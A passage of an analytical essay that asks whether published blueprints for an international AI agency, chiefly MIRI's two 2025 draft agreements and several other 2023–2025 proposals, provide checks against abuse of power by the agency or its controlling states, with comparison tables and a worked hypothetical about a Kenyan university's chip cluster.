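# Do published AI governance blueprints neglect abuse by the governing body itself?

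## Proposed international AI agencies and how one could abuse its powers

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published plans for an international body with power to limit, inspect or halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these blueprints are draft treaties. Others outline an agency and its tasks and leave the legal text to diplomats. No state has adopted any of them. Critics complain that the blueprints deal in detail with countries that cheat, but only briefly with a governing body that misuses its powers. The governing body here means every organ that would run the regime: the decision-making council, the technical staff and their head.

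### Why people propose such a body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that a state can regulate its own developers strictly and still be harmed by a model trained or released elsewhere. Such a model might help to design dangerous chemicals, write code for cyberattacks, or fail in a use where an accident would have global consequences. Rivalry makes the problem worse, because a country that expects to gain power from AI has reason to go easy on its own companies, and opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. The paper, whose eleven authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, outlines four institutions. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help governments to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper compares it with the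 agencies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In 2025, MIRI published two draft agreements that would forbid this. Its *Summary* of the November draft treats the race to ASI as a coordination problem in which nobody gains from machines that escape control, but each state fears falling behind if it stops alone. A ban that each side can verify would ease that fear. MIRI adds that without one, a state convinced of the danger might attack a rival's AI facilities, and it proposes inspection and dispute settlement as alternatives to war.

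### The powers on offer

An agency that enforces a ban, like the one in MIRI's November draft, needs many more powers than one that only writes standards. The draft divides these powers between an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a staff organ called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB).

- Setting limits. MIRI measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations that a run uses. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring, and signatories would forbid any above 10²⁴. About 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, on an estimate that MIRI cites, so the ceiling is well below what companies were already doing. The CTB could change the figures.
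- Approving training runs. The developer of a monitored run would report its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, and the CTB could pause the run if its findings were alarming.
- Tracking chips. States would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities. The CTB would also watch chip factories and approve sales of advanced chips.
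- Classifying research. A division of the CTB would decide which research to control and which to prohibit. Its remit would include methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, and also work on more efficient chips.
- Inspecting sites. Any signatory could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice examination of a facility.
- Authorising penalties. After confirming a violation, the council could demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what MIRI calls Protective Actions, which extend to cyber and military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

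The enforcement functions that Ho and colleagues list are milder: standards, help implementing them, audits, licences, and the management of inputs such as models, computing power and data. But a body that grants licences can also refuse them. A well-funded university laboratory's cluster has roughly 16 chips, so whoever controlled the powers in the November draft could decide which countries' companies and universities do serious AI work.

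### Noncompliance and abuse

Noncompliance is rule-breaking by those whom the governing body polices, such as a company that hides a cluster or a state that trains a model above the limit. Abuse is the use of the governing body's powers outside their purpose, whether by its own staff or by states that control it. For example, an inspector might copy a lawful company's designs for a competitor back home. A state with something to hide has a strong reason to accuse inspectors of spying, and sometimes the accusation will be true, so someone has to be able to tell whether it is.

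In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane count two kinds of abuse. The first is the unauthorised or illegitimate exercise of power, and the second is decisions that those judging them find unwise or unjust. The complaint against the blueprints concerns the first. If the CTB set a limit too low because its scientists misread the evidence, that would be an honest and expensive mistake, but not abuse in this narrower sense.

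What counts as an illegitimate use of delegated power depends on how one understands the official's role, and Grant and Keohane describe two views. On the principal–agent view, the official is an instrument and fails by departing from what the principal wants. On the trustee view, the official has discretion and owes loyalty to the purposes of the office, which may mean defying the people who appointed them, as judges sometimes must. The difference would matter if, for example, the United States and China told the CTB to hold back a third country's lawful industry. Staff who obeyed would fully meet the principal–agent standard but fail the trustee standard. A definition of abuse based on purpose follows the trustee view, so it would cover this case.

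An agency with the powers in the November draft could go wrong in at least five ways. The examples are invented.

- Powerful members use the body against others. Two council members order one inspection after another of a third country's data centres, to slow its companies down.
- The mandate grows. An agency founded to stop superintelligence begins to forbid chatbots that criticise member governments.
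- Enforcement becomes selective. Inspectors close a 20-chip cluster in a small state and overlook one of 2,000 chips in a country that pays much of the budget.
- Someone misuses collected information. An official takes the code that a developer submitted for approval and gives it to the intelligence service of the official's own country.
- The body entrenches itself. The head of staff buries test results that would justify looser limits, because the agency would shrink if the limits went.

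Growth of the mandate is the hardest of these to recognise. MIRI expects better algorithms and hardware to make dangerous models cheaper to train, so an agency doing its job properly would have to lower its limits over time and watch more people. An agency seeking more control would do the same, and an outsider who sees only the new limit could not tell the two apart. Someone independent of the agency would have to see the reasons for the change and the evidence behind it.

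### Prior checks and later checks

A check is a rule that lets someone block, review, reverse or punish another's use of a power. Prior checks apply before the power is used, and later checks apply afterwards. Grant and Keohane give an example of each from the United States Constitution. The president's veto can stop a bill from becoming law, while impeachment punishes an official for something already done. They use "checks and balances" only for prior checks and call later ones "accountability", though they point out that the prospect of punishment also deters people in advance.

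An international AI agency's powers could be checked before it acts or afterwards. A council could vote before inspectors travel, for example, or a tribunal could compensate a company for a training run that inspectors wrongly stopped. Prior checks take time, which is a serious drawback if a dangerous run is already under way. Later checks let the agency act quickly, but they suit some powers much better than others. A court can order the return of confiscated chips, but it cannot undo an air strike on a data centre or erase what a competitor has learned from stolen code.

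### Seven ways to hold a body to account

Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics, all of which check power after it has been used. For each mechanism, the last column of the table gives a question to ask about a blueprint.

| Mechanism | Who holds the body to account | What misconduct costs | Question for a blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organisation | Career prospects | Who can dismiss an inspector, or the head of staff, and on what grounds? |
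| Supervisory | Member states | Freedom to act, or office | Which states supervise the body, and who supervises them? |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | Can members withhold money, and could one large payer paralyse the body? |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from narrower authority to criminal penalties | Can an injured state, company or person bring a case? |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Access to capital, or its price | Does the body need money from anyone who could take it elsewhere? |
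| Peer | Comparable organisations | Cooperation and support | Does any outside institution evaluate the body's technical findings? |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | Does the body publish enough for outsiders to judge it? |

Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rest mainly on delegation, meaning that the body answers to those who gave it power or to the law they made. Market, peer and reputational accountability let others take part in holding it to account. Market accountability will seldom matter for a treaty agency funded by state contributions.

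In a conclusion that favours the drafters, Grant and Keohane find that multilateral organisations such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are more accountable than companies, campaign groups or undemocratic states, even though they draw most of the critics' complaints. Governments sit on their boards and fund them. An AI agency answerable to states would have the same supervisors and funders from the start, and a director who abused its powers would have a good deal to fear from them.

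"The principal lines of accountability run to powerful states", in the article's words, and those states answer to few others. They face little beyond the disapproval of their peers and damage to their reputation. France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq in 2003 but did not prevent it. So the mechanisms that restrain an agency's staff do least to restrain its most powerful members, who would be the most likely culprits if anyone turned the agency against other countries.

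The article also covers a restraint outside the seven, called a negotiation constraint. When several parties must agree before anything happens, each can refuse to go along with the others' abuses. In discussing networks of national officials, Grant and Keohane warn that this constraint depends on diversity among the parties, because similar parties are more likely to collude. On a two-member council, rivalry between the United States and China would probably protect each from the other, but it would protect a third country only while the two disagreed.

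Secrecy further weakens the accountability mechanisms on the list. All of them depend on information, and market, peer and reputational accountability require it to be widely available. An AI agency would hold trade secrets and knowledge of dangerous capabilities, and under MIRI's November draft the details of its model tests would stay secret by default. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it leaves outsiders with little information for judging the agency. The comparison with existing organisations is also limited, because many of those in the article lend money or settle trade disputes. An AI agency could halt a training run immediately, and cutting its budget the following year would be a slow penalty for misusing that power.

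### What would count as neglect

Any document that leaves something out is easy to accuse of neglect. To test the accusation against a blueprint, one can pick one power and one kind of abuse, then look for a rule that specifies who may object, what standard they apply, how they get the facts and what they can do in response. A blueprint can fail this test in three ways.

- Silence. The drafters provide no check. They let inspectors enter a laboratory, for example, and include no rule on inspectors who copy what they find there.
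- Deferral. The drafters leave the matter to a later annex, such as a complaints procedure that the parties will negotiate after the treaty takes effect.
- Self-policing. The drafters provide a check and put it in the hands of the very actor it should restrain, as when a council hears complaints about its own decisions.

Deferral is the most debatable of the three. Negotiators often settle principles before procedures, so an unwritten annex proves little about anyone's intentions. When inspections can begin is a better guide. The drafters have only postponed some work if inspections must wait for the complaints procedure. But if inspections begin at once and the procedure can be put off indefinitely, the agency has inspection powers from the first day without a complaints procedure.

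Self-policing is easier to miss, because the text may contain an article that looks like oversight. Whether a provision amounts to self-policing also depends on whose abuse it is meant to prevent. A council's power to dismiss the head of staff, for example, is a check on the staff but not on the council. A blueprint can therefore guard well against corrupt inspectors but neglect abuse by the states that direct them, and a single verdict on the whole document would hide that difference.

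### Official talks in late 2026

No international body yet has the power to limit, inspect or halt AI development. Governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but their talks are far short of any blueprint. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's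 visit* (2026), refers simply to an AI dialogue. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include such an agreement. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office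 set out four guardrails for the compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. The independent checks would apply to companies, and the announcement includes no new agency.

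## What MIRI's two 2025 drafts say about checks on the governing body

MIRI published the first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In November, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with notes on the reasoning and precedents behind each article. Both texts have fifteen articles in the same order, and whole paragraphs match word for word.

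The drafters offer both texts as illustrations. They admit in the introduction to the September draft that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law, and they call their figures best guesses in the November draft. A missing clause may therefore be an oversight. The changes they made between September and November are better evidence of what they wanted, and many of those changes concern who controls the governing body.

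### Limits common to both drafts

Both drafts legally define superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the working rules in both drafts use compute thresholds, with monitoring above 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴. Parties would also ban post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. This lower ceiling is for models that companies built before the agreement took effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Developers have probably released many of these openly, so a ban can stop large modifications but not ordinary use.

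Both drafts also require governments to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an undeclared cluster within this limit could therefore reach the reporting threshold in about a week, but would need impractically long to train a banned model.

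Article II of both drafts also requires the parties to presume that a developer who trains a model in breach of the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Evidence of such an aim permits Protective Actions, and neither draft includes a way to rebut the presumption. The staff can also lower the limits, which extends the presumption to more people.

### Who would hold each power

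The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with three organs. All parties would meet in a conference at least once a year, an Executive Council of 15 states would take most decisions, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work. The November draft has no annual conference. Its council would start with two members instead of 15, and the CTB would replace the secretariat.

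| Power | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Overall policy and budget | Conference of all parties, one vote each | Executive Council |
| Seats on the council | Five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, ten for states that the conference elects for two years | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority, with no vetoes | By consensus; each member can also veto CTB decisions |
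| Funding | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | Both council members |
| Emergency changes to limits | Director-General alone for 30 days, then a council majority | Director-General alone for 30 days, then both council members |
| Approving training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | ISIA; 30 days' silence counts as approval unless ISIA extends the period | American and Chinese inspectors on site, both in writing, with no deadline |
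| Exceptions to the training limits | Two-thirds of the council | CTB, unless a council member vetoes |
| Information about declared training runs | ISIA keeps it unless it finds a violation, then informs all parties | CTB passes it to the United States and China |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, with ISIA free to observe | 14 days' notice and CTB approval |
| Switching off chips | Owners power down hardware whose use ISIA cannot verify | The same, plus possible remote disabling by the council |
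| Challenge inspections | Council majority | Both council members |
| Interviews with AI researchers | ISIA staff | American and Chinese interviewers; the home state may oversee |
| Findings of violation | Council majority | Both council members |
| Review of Protective Actions | Council, which reports to the conference | Council |
| Amendments | Any party may propose one, and any party can block it | Council alone; other parties may send recommendations |

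The council in the November draft needs consensus for every proactive decision, so it could not act against a member that objected. China could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, a finding that it was in violation, or a censure for striking a foreign data centre. The United States could do the same. Every other party could face an inspection or an adverse finding whenever the two agreed. Under the September draft, no state has this immunity. The five permanent members of the Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto. Eight of 15 votes are enough to order an inspection anywhere, so the five would need the support of three elected members to order one.

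The same asymmetry applies to remote disabling, which the November draft lists among possible verification methods. The council could disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified", a lower standard than finding that someone broke the rules. It would need the consent of the United States or China to disable that country's chips this way.

The November draft mostly tightens control over the staff. A single council member can veto a CTB decision, whereas under the September draft, opponents would need enough votes to deny it a majority. A Director-General who overstepped would therefore be easier to stop under the November draft, provided that the United States or China wanted to. Removing the Director-General would be harder, because a recall needs consensus and a state that favored the Director-General could block it.

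The drafts differ even more in how they handle information. Under the September draft, ISIA may not share what it learns about a declared training run unless it concludes that the run breaks the treaty. Under the November draft, the CTB must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to support verification efforts that build on the two countries' intelligence services. A CTB official who sent a company's code to Washington and Beijing would therefore be following Article X rather than abusing the office. No rule covers what the two governments may do with the material afterwards. Article IV gives some protection, since it permits review of code and data at the developer's own site and forbids inspectors to take data away.

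Other clauses in the November draft are hard to reconcile with this duty to share. Article XIII denies parties access to models they did not train, but Article IV lets the CTB demand copies of a model during and after training, and Article X does not exempt those copies from sharing. Article X also allows the CTB to disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but a few paragraphs later it requires the CTB to withhold nothing from the two powers.

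The November draft narrows the body's mandate over research. The September draft would restrict any improvement in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft would restrict only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and it explicitly permits work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. An official would therefore find it harder to justify banning an ordinary chatbot study. But the Research Controls division, to which every party sends a representative, may change the definition of restricted research. Neither draft specifies how those representatives would decide.

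### Why the drafters gave up the central agency

One of the drafters explained in an online discussion that the team had moved away from a highly centralised authority that did the verifying itself. The new body would help states coordinate, while the key members, above all the United States and China, would do most of the verification with their existing intelligence services. The drafter described the change from "treaty" to "agreement" as mostly rhetorical.

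Scher and colleagues give fuller reasons in their notes. No agreement could work without both countries, and each would want to judge for itself whether the other was cheating. Two separate verification efforts also provide redundancy. There is no precedent for an intelligence service inside the CTB that is good enough to reassure governments, and states that fear superintelligence have strong reasons to keep watch anyway. Scher and colleagues centralise only what they think they must, such as maintaining the limits, so that states give up as little autonomy as possible. They also want the agreement to adapt quickly, which is easier when few parties have to approve a change.

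Those are good reasons for giving the United States and China strong guarantees against each other. They do much less to explain why the other parties should lose their vote on the budget, or what would protect those parties if the two countries acted together. The council may invite states of its choosing to its debates and show them sensitive information, but those states have no vote. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join as they come to understand the danger. Access to AI infrastructure would be an inducement, and countries that refused could face sanctions. They leave the council's eventual membership to negotiation because powerful states will join only on terms that suit them. They also list authoritarian misuse as a risk of the agreement, but consider it a smaller risk than on the present course.

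### The checks that remain

Both drafts keep several restraints on the people who would use the new powers.

- Recall of the Director-General. The council can recall the Director-General before the end of the four-year term, which it can renew once. Neither draft lists grounds for recall or includes a procedure for disciplining an inspector. The Director-General may also create and disband technical divisions, and no exception protects the division for Legal and Compliance.
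- The 30-day limit on emergency changes. The Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Nothing in either draft prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31.
- A cap on challenge inspections. Inspectors may carry out at most 20 in one party's territory each year. This would limit harassment, but the council that orders the inspections can also raise the cap. The cap does not cover the continuous monitoring of declared clusters.
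- Jointly approved inspectors. The inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must both approve the team, so a government can refuse someone it suspects of spying. If the body's own analysis prompts the inspection, no state has asked for it, and the drafts leave open who gives the second approval.
- Rules on conduct. Inspectors must protect sensitive information and report only what bears on the agreement. The November draft also lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews "to ensure no misconduct", one of the few places where the drafters write openly about bad behaviour by the people doing the checking. No penalty accompanies these rules.
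- Conditions on Protective Actions. A state needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. Force is a last resort outside emergencies. The state may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change, and it must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

The last of these has more detail than the rest put together, and Scher and colleagues say they spelled it out partly to prevent misuse. The council reviews each action, and a party can complain about one. But the attacking state judges its own evidence first, and the review may come after the attack. Other parties must refrain from reprisals and sanctions if the action was "measured", so the victim's allies would give up their usual means of protest before anyone had settled whether the attack was lawful.

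Most of these checks restrain the staff, or a state acting alone. Far fewer restrain the council.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and appeals

Article XI, on disputes, is almost identical in the two drafts. Any party may raise a concern about how another party is implementing the agreement. The complainant notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the complainant can ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter.

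The procedure suits a dispute between two governments but not a complaint about the body itself, because there is no other party to give an explanation and a complaint about the council would go to the council. Neither draft requires a member to stand aside when its own conduct is at issue. Under the September draft, an accused member would have one vote among 15, while under the November draft it could block the finding. The conference in the September draft might offer another forum, since it sets overall policy, but its stated role in compliance is to consider what the council reports to it.

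Even a sympathetic council would have trouble finding a remedy in Article XI. The article's measures, from extra monitoring to Protective Actions, penalize states that break the rules. None would compensate a laboratory that inspectors had wrongly closed or discipline the official who closed it.

The whistleblower rules also focus on offences by those the body polices. Both drafts protect people who report violations of the agreement or activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, and the examples include concealed chips, secret training runs and false declarations. An inspector who reported a colleague for selling trade secrets would have to argue that the sale violated the duty of confidentiality in Article X. That argument might succeed, but a frightened employee would want clearer protection. The ban on retaliation binds the parties, and neither draft extends it to the body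 as an employer. The drafts do forbid the body to reveal a whistleblower's identity without authorisation and treat such a leak as a violation, but they refer it to the council for the same ill-suited penalties.

Neither draft allows an outside court to hear a case. Scher and colleagues modelled Article XI on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they mention referral to the International Court of Justice when discussing the Convention in their notes, but they did not include such a route in the article. Neither draft provides for an outside auditor, and the only auditors in the two texts are those whom the governing body, or the United States and China, would place inside research organisations.

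Individuals and companies have no right of appeal. The September draft lets governments appeal to the Director-General or the council when ISIA takes too long to approve a training run. The November draft drops this appeal and the 30-day deadline, so an inspector from either power could hold up a company's training run indefinitely without giving a reason. Neither draft limits how long the staff can pause a run or lets the developer appeal against the pause.

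The drafters leave several questions for later annexes, including the exact definition of AI chips, the monitoring of factories and the destruction of old hardware. Appeals and audits are not among those questions, so the drafters have not simply postponed them. By the test of neglect, the missing court and auditor count as silence, and the council's jurisdiction over complaints about itself counts as self-policing.

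The November draft and its notes conflict only on amendments. According to the notes, major revisions need substantial support from the parties and must clear a high bar, because overzealous actors might otherwise impose restrictions that "inconvenience the public for little-to-no benefit". Under Article XIV, however, an amendment takes effect as soon as the council reaches consensus, which initially requires only two governments to agree. Other parties would receive the proposal with an explanation but have no vote. The notes' description fits the September draft's rule much better and may be left over from it. Under that rule, a third of the parties must support an amendment before anyone formally considers it, and a single objection then defeats it.

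The September rule is a limited barrier to a wider mandate because some extensions don't need an amendment. The staff can change many definitions and methods, including the numerical limits, with the approval of a council majority. A state that could block a new article by objecting might therefore be unable to stop a much lower limit on chips.

### A university with 12 chips

Suppose that the Director-General cuts the cluster limit overnight from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, which Scher and colleagues give as an example of a limit that the CTB might need. Suppose also that a university in Kenya owns 12 H100s, worth about $375,000 at 2025 prices, and that Kenya has no seat on the council. The procedure would be the same whether the cut was a sensible response to a more efficient training method or an attempt to squeeze small laboratories out of the field.

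The Director-General alone decides whether waiting would pose a security risk, and neither draft requires anyone to publish the evidence. By contrast, a state that attacks a data centre must publish its reasons.

By morning the university has a covered cluster, and Kenya must ensure that it is housed in a declared, monitored facility. Governments had 120 days to do this when the agreement first took effect, but neither draft provides a new grace period when the limit changes. Kenya may not split the machine into two groups of six, because Article V forbids governments from breaking up a cluster to escape the rules. Moving it to a monitored data centre normally requires 14 days' notice and, under the November draft, the CTB's approval. Kenya could declare the university's own machine room and invite inspectors, if any are available. Otherwise, the safest course is to switch the machine off.

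The university has no recourse of its own under either draft. The Research Controls division would answer the university's questions about which research the rules restrict, and could change a boundary at its request, but that procedure does not cover cluster size. The university might sue its government in a Kenyan court, but a judgment there would not change the limit on cluster size.

Kenya's government can do more, and its prospects depend on the draft.

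Under the September draft, Kenya can take its objection to the 15 council members, who must try to reach consensus and then vote if they haven't done so after 24 hours. The cut lasts beyond 30 days only if a majority of those present and voting accept it, so if all 15 vote, Kenya needs eight on its side. The draft leaves unclear whether a vote could end the cut before the 30 days are up. Kenya can also raise the matter at the conference, where it has one vote like every other member. The conference has no express power to reverse the cut, but it controls the budget and fills ten of the council's seats, five each year, so council members who want to be re-elected have some reason to listen. Recalling the Director-General would take ten council votes if all 15 members took part.

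Under the November draft, Kenya needs the support of only one other country, either the United States or China. Either can veto the cut, and the old limit returns after 30 days unless both approve. Kenya is better off than under the September draft if the Director-General has acted alone and one of the two powers opposes the cut.

If both powers want the cut, Kenya has very little recourse. It can complain under Article XI, but only to the two governments that approved the cut. It can recommend an amendment, but it must submit this through the Director-General, who made the cut, and the council need not adopt it. It can attend a review conference, but these take place every three years and have no stated power to decide anything.

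Kenya might let the university carry on anyway. The council could then order a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours, and demand that Kenya give up the hardware. Having 12 chips would not by itself trigger the presumption that someone is building superintelligence, because that presumption applies to breaches of the training limits in Article IV. But 12 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about ten days on the drafters' assumptions, and an unapproved run above that level would breach those limits.

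Kenya would lose far more than the university's machine by leaving the agreement. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable every covered cluster and all its advanced chip-making equipment. Under the new limit, that would include every cluster in Kenya larger than 8 H100-equivalents. Other states could still take Protective Actions against Kenya after it left if they had credible evidence of work on superintelligence.

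If the cut lapses after 30 days, the university can switch its machine back on. Neither draft provides compensation for the lost month.

### MIRI's 2026 versions

The later versions keep this allocation of power. In its 2026 summary, MIRI describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China, so it may never expand. The vetoes are the same, and amendments are left to council consensus, which matches the article but conflicts with the November note. MIRI also presents the council as a possible neutral arbitrator. It could be neutral in a dispute between Kenya and Brazil, for example, but hardly in a complaint by either country against the United States.

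*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) appeared in a new version in July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its abstract is unchanged and still centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. Two follow-up posts from MIRI also concern evasion. One, from November 2025, addresses the objection that countries outside the agreement could undermine it by developing superintelligence themselves. The other, from April 2026, considers whether covert training spread across many sites could undermine it.

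## What other blueprints from 2023 to 2025 provide

MIRI's two drafts share much of their wording, so a gap in both may reflect only one team's habits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that a growing number of proposals call for such agreements. Four proposals by other groups describe international control of AI in enough detail to ask who decides, who can block or reverse a decision, who outside the governing body can complain, and what happens to officials who misuse their power.

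- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.
- Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets out a treaty that would forbid AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
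- Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, outline an umbrella treaty with separate protocols on particular problems. They wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.
- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let authorities stop large training runs.

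Of these, only Miotti's is a legal text, so its omissions would have legal effect. A company could complain under the treaty only if an article allowed it. The other three are policy papers, which leave out most of what a treaty would need, including much that their writers take for granted. If a paper omits voting, budgets and staffing as well as appeals, the missing appeals are weak evidence of neglect. They are stronger evidence if the paper explains in detail how to catch rule-breakers but gives no detail on how to restrain the people who catch them.

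| Blueprint | Who decides | Who can block or reverse a decision | Who outside can complain | Officials who misuse power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (policy paper) | Not specified | Nobody named | Nobody named | Prison for leaking secrets; nothing on other misconduct |
| Compute-cap treaty (legal draft) | States enforce; a future agency adjusts the thresholds | A yearly conference reviews the main threshold, with no stated power to overrule the agency | States, but only against one another | Nothing |
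| Framework Convention (policy paper) | A council, with advice from other bodies | The council controls the joint laboratory's largest runs; an adjudicator recommends remedies | States, through the adjudicator | Nothing |
| Pause Button (policy paper) | Left open: a national regulator, a treaty body or a group of states | Several keyholders might have to approve a model's release | Nobody named | Nothing |

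The last column is nearly empty. None of the four has a procedure for dismissing an inspector or the head of an agency, whereas the council in both MIRI drafts can recall the Director-General. The texts differ a good deal in the other columns.

### A monopoly without an outside judge

Of these blueprints, MAGIC most clearly confirms the complaint that they neglect abuse by the governing body. Its consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI with more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would order cloud companies to prevent larger training runs, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Leading researchers would work in one highly secure facility to find designs that are safe from the start. They would begin at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model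 in 2023, and move on to more capable systems only after proving the earlier ones safe.

The paper names nobody outside the consortium to judge that proof. The consortium would also lower the compute limit as algorithms improved, so it would decide how far its own monopoly extended. A company shut out by a lower limit would have nobody to ask whether the change protected the public or only the consortium.

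Hausenloy and colleagues mention a monitoring agency that would make sure researchers follow the best safety techniques, but leave open whether it would belong to the consortium or watch it from outside. They add in their conclusion that an auditing body could complement MAGIC. Either body could develop into a real check on careless research, but it isn't obvious that either would help if careful researchers built a safe and very capable system and then let one member state use it against the others.

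Member states would have some influence, though the paper includes no voting rule. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad membership because a ban works better with many members and because poorer countries would otherwise have no say in a technology that affects them. They also want the benefits shared fairly, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Because openness conflicts with security, they suggest broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. Research results would be vetted before being shared, even with scientists from member countries. Most members would therefore give up the right to build advanced AI without being able to see what the consortium built, and the members that could see it would have the least reason to object.

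The paper goes into far more detail about disloyal scientists. All scientists would work in separate compartments on machines with no internet connection, after strict background checks and under "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar work after they left. A scientist who discovered that colleagues were preparing a cyberweapon for one government would have good reason to fear these rules, because the paper makes no exception for reporting wrongdoing and names no office to receive such reports. The only precaution against self-interested staff is that selectors would consider conflicts of interest during recruitment.

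Hausenloy and colleagues offer MAGIC as one possible arrangement among several, and they expressly leave aside the legal rules that a ban would need. Their paper is also short, so the lack of a voting rule is unsurprising. Still, it does include non-compete clauses and a suggestion that Singapore might host the facility. Each of its four main parts also ends with a passage on limitations. These passages cover the weakness of compute as a measure of danger, the slowness and possible misuse of safety research, the loss of innovation under central control, and the tension between openness and security. They do not cover the risk that the consortium would use its monopoly against other people. Scher and colleagues, by comparison, do list authoritarian misuse among the risks of their agreement.

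To remedy the loss of innovation, the consortium could consist of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. Researchers in one laboratory might then also notice misconduct in another. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest the network to improve the science, though, and they warn that it would make security and control harder.

### An agency for later negotiation

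Miotti's proposed treaty would leave most enforcement to states. Each would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP on its own territory, regulate those above 10²¹, report the locations of its large concentrations of advanced chips, and prepare emergency plans for stopping a dangerous training run. The treaty would not create an international agency, and Article VI would only commit states to negotiating one in good faith.

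By the test of neglect set out earlier, this deferral is fairly harmless. No agency inspectors could enter a laboratory until states had agreed on a further text, and even the protocol for independent evaluators is left to later talks. Governments could write the complaints procedure at the same time as the inspection powers, so a negotiator who wanted strong safeguards would have lost nothing by signing.

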